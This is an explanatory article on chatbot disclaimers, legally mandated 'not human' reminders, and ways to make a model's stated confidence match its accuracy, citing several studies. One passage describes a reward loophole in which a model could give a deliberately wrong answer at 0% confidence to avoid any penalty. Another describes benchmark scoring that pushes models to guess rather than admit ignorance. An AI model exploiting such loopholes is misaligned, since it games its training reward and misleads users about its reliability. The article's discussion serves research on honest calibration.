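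A disclaimer also doesn't entitle a company to advertise whatever it likes. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, fined DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such marketing can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is supposed to raise. A company may advertise its assistant as reliable while warning in small print under its answers that it makes mistakes.

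### Reminders required by law

After several suicides linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, New York and California passed laws requiring a routine caveat, a regular reminder to users that the chatbot is not human. The idea is that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel human emotion.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They cite several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew that their companions were not human and became strongly attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A reminder gives such users no new information.

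Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may even strengthen their attachment to it. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminding an isolated person that their one source of support is not a person could make them feel more alone. They warn that, in the most extreme case, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They mention a young person whose final message expressed that wish.

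The claim that reminders fail is better supported than the claim that they cause harm. In the large banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect, but participants discussed a personal conflict in a single conversation, so the result is weak evidence about people who have depended on a chatbot for months. The possible harms are inferred from related research and individual cases rather than from a trial of the reminders, but they are serious enough to justify running one before more governments copy the rule.

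Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder may do less harm in a less emotional conversation, and want researchers to find out when a chatbot should give or withhold one. A law that requires reminders at regular intervals makes it difficult to choose the right moment, because they appear even when the user is most distressed.

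## Matching expressed confidence to real accuracy

A hedge can point to the answers most likely to be wrong, unlike a reminder that appears on a schedule. To place hedges well, the model needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of being right, and its wording has to convey that estimate. Models often have a usable estimate that readers can't infer from the wording.

### What the model's confidence shows and readers miss

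In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. They gave multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen letter (A, B, C or D). For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

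The researchers then asked people to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw the answer and an explanation but not the model's internal confidence. One group of 122 read ordinary explanations. Another group of 179 read explanations that the researchers had told the model to write as if it were unsure, somewhat sure or sure, with wording such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Each person judged 40 answers.

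The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination. To calculate calibration error, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of those answers are right, the error for that group is 0.30. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between the model's and the readers' scores on each measure.

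A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and adds "I'm 80% sure" to every answer has perfect calibration, but its discrimination is 0.5 because this routine caveat is the same on right and wrong answers. A caveat that appears on 12 of 20 wrong answers and 8 of 80 right ones has a discrimination score of 0.75, counting ties as half.

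| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

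With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's confidence, the gap between readers' ability to tell them apart and the model's own shrank by between a third and two thirds.

However, no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Participants saw all three kinds of wording regardless of the model's confidence, and Steyvers and colleagues later kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 0.203 and its discrimination score was 0.649, which is still an improvement but a smaller one. The researchers found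 similar benefits with another 81 people and a different way of rewriting the explanations.

The choice of questions also affects how overconfident readers appear. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those shown to participants, because the researchers chose to include many questions on which it was unsure. A participant who correctly believed that the model was usually right about trivia would have looked overconfident. Such general optimism can't explain the poor discrimination, though, since raising every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

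Matched wording helped participants see when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to improve on its answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

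### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them identify errors. Average discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

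Boilerplate might also raise readers' confidence in an answer, even though it is meant as a warning. A paragraph about individual circumstances and the value of professional advice makes the answer longer and perhaps makes it look more thorough. This is an inference, because the experiment did not include boilerplate. Its extra words mostly discussed the answer itself, and general warnings may be less persuasive.

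### A reward for honest confidence

A developer could read a model's internal confidence and choose wording to match, but Steyvers and colleagues had to prompt the model twice to do this. A developer could also train the model to state its confidence accurately.

When developers train models on questions with known answers, they often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I'm certain it's B" and "I'm guessing, but B" then get the same reward, so the reward doesn't teach the model when to use each phrase.

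A squared-error penalty, known as the Brier score, puts a price on stated confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and *q*² for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time can expect these penalties:

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
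| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |

The same holds for any true chance *p* of being right:

expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The stated confidence affects only the last term, (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. The model therefore minimizes its penalty by stating its confidence honestly, since overstating and understating it both increase the penalty. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

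Used alone, the penalty has a loophole. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by subtracting the penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then:

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, and a deliberate mistake scores 0. The model scores highest when it gives its most likely answer and states that answer's true chance of being right.

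Some proper scoring rules fail in this combination. A logarithmic penalty also makes honesty optimal, but it has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.5 and the expected penalty is about 0.69, a net loss of 0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score better, at 0.

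### Results of the training

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained one version on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. They trained another version on mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained the same model with a reward for correctness alone.

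| Test and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Paragraph questions, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Six unfamiliar test sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six unfamiliar test sets, combined reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

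The results for the unfamiliar test sets come from the models trained on the paragraph questions. The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on the paragraph questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

The improvement in discrimination matters more for users. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence gave no indication of which answers were right. The combined reward changed that, but on paragraph questions a right answer still had only a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, even though calibration was nearly perfect. Li and Steyvers found that people who get feedback can learn to correct for a consistently overconfident AI. But practice can't recover information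 that the stated confidence doesn't contain.

A model's confidence often separates its right answers from its wrong ones only weakly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that scores for this ability, called discrimination, cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would have to discard more than half of its right ones. Hedging those answers would be better for the user than withholding them, but most of the model's right answers would then carry a hedge, and users might learn to treat the hedges as false alarms.

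This training also avoids the penalty that raters and reward models tend to place on doubt, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right. This dependence is also its main limit, because a program must be able to check the answers, and many requests for advice have no such answer. Later training on ordinary preference data could bring back the penalty and undo some of the improvement. Some questions also have several defensible answers, as the medical students' ambiguous cases did. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends this kind of training to sets of answers, which may suit such questions better.

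### Tests that penalise "I don't know"

Developers compare models on public tests, and the way these tests are marked can discourage a model from admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model tuned for high scores should always guess.

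The researchers illustrated the result by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

They propose that each question should state how sure the model must be before it answers. If that threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects this score for answering:

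*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Answering raises the score on average only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

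Their argument applies more clearly to "I don't know" than to hedges. A multiple-choice test can mark "I'm not sure, but B" as right when B is right, so the hedge neither gains nor loses points. Such tests encourage guessing and give models no reason to hedge accurately, but they don't necessarily discourage hedges. Language models used as graders, however, tend to mark hedged answers down.

The proposed marking also allows only answering or declining. Someone asking about ibuprofen may be better off with a probable answer that clearly explains what is uncertain. And the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but consider it impractical, because the harm varies with the problem and the user.

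### Different readings of the same words

Even a model with a good estimate of how likely it is to be right usually has to express it in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89% likely, with an average of 42%. People also read the word differently depending on the stakes, taking it to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia even when the two conditions were equally common. A hedge that accurately conveys a 40% chance to one reader may therefore suggest near certainty to another.

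Models can also lose information when they put their confidence into words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had language models convert probability words into numbers and back again. Most were consistent, but for a few the link between words and numbers was no better than chance. Such a model could estimate its accuracy well and still choose the wrong phrase.

Numbers would remove some of this ambiguity, but Ulmer and colleagues warn that they can make the model seem more precise than it is and that people who struggle with numbers may misread them. Readers also disagree about what a confidence score measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight regular AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence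 meant the AI had already checked the answer and there was no need to check it again, so even an accurate "85% confident" could lead that person to check less.

Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Most screenshots included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is tiny, given that the percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low.

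The effect may have been small because each person saw only one screenshot and had nothing to compare it with. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people saw all three levels of confidence, and the wording strongly affected their judgments. Hedges may stand out only when other answers lack them, which would be another reason not to hedge everything. But the two experiments differed in many other ways. Warren and colleagues also measured opinions, so their result can't show how the signs affect what people do.

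### Tests with users

Most research on training models to express confidence evaluates the models without users. Damani and colleagues, for example, measured their model's confidence on standard tests. Ulmer and colleagues found that most of the 53 technical papers they surveyed used only numbers to express uncertainty, although people talking to a chatbot usually see words.

*LACIE* (2024) describes training in which the model's reward depends on how a simulated listener responds to its answers. The researchers tested it by having people play a trivia game, accepting or rejecting answers that supposedly came from a teammate. They left out questions a person already knew the answer to, so that people had to judge by how the answer sounded. The training led people to accept 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones as before, which raised the share of accepted answers that were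 right by 15 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence than a calibration score because people had to act on the wording. But the game used trivia questions with no real consequences, and players could not look anything up, so it doesn't show whether trained hedges make people check answers.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of right and wrong confidence labels. In the study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a scripted AI that was right half the time. The AI labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice), misleading on seven, and medium on the other five.

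Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with helpful confidence labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. People tended to accept wrong advice labeled with high confidence and reject correct advice labeled with low confidence. The labels affected decisions, but no group saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show whether labels improve decisions overall. The helpful labels were perfectly accurate, and no current training method produces labels nearly that accurate.

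Confidence estimates from real models have produced weaker results. Villavicencio and colleagues displayed uncertainty using GPT-4o mini's own estimates, without selecting answers on which those estimates were good, and detected no improvement in people's medical answers. They note that such estimates often remain too high when the answer is wrong. Their result may therefore reflect poor estimates, difficult questions or the displays themselves. A trial that used the same display with both accurate and inaccurate estimates could help separate these explanations.

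As with the random hedges in the medical experiment, people may respond to hedges that contain no information. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a science and mathematics tutor that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Students adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Participants were not fully randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Li and colleagues recommend making the expressions of uncertainty more credible and finding ways to keep students working on a problem after they stop using the chatbot.
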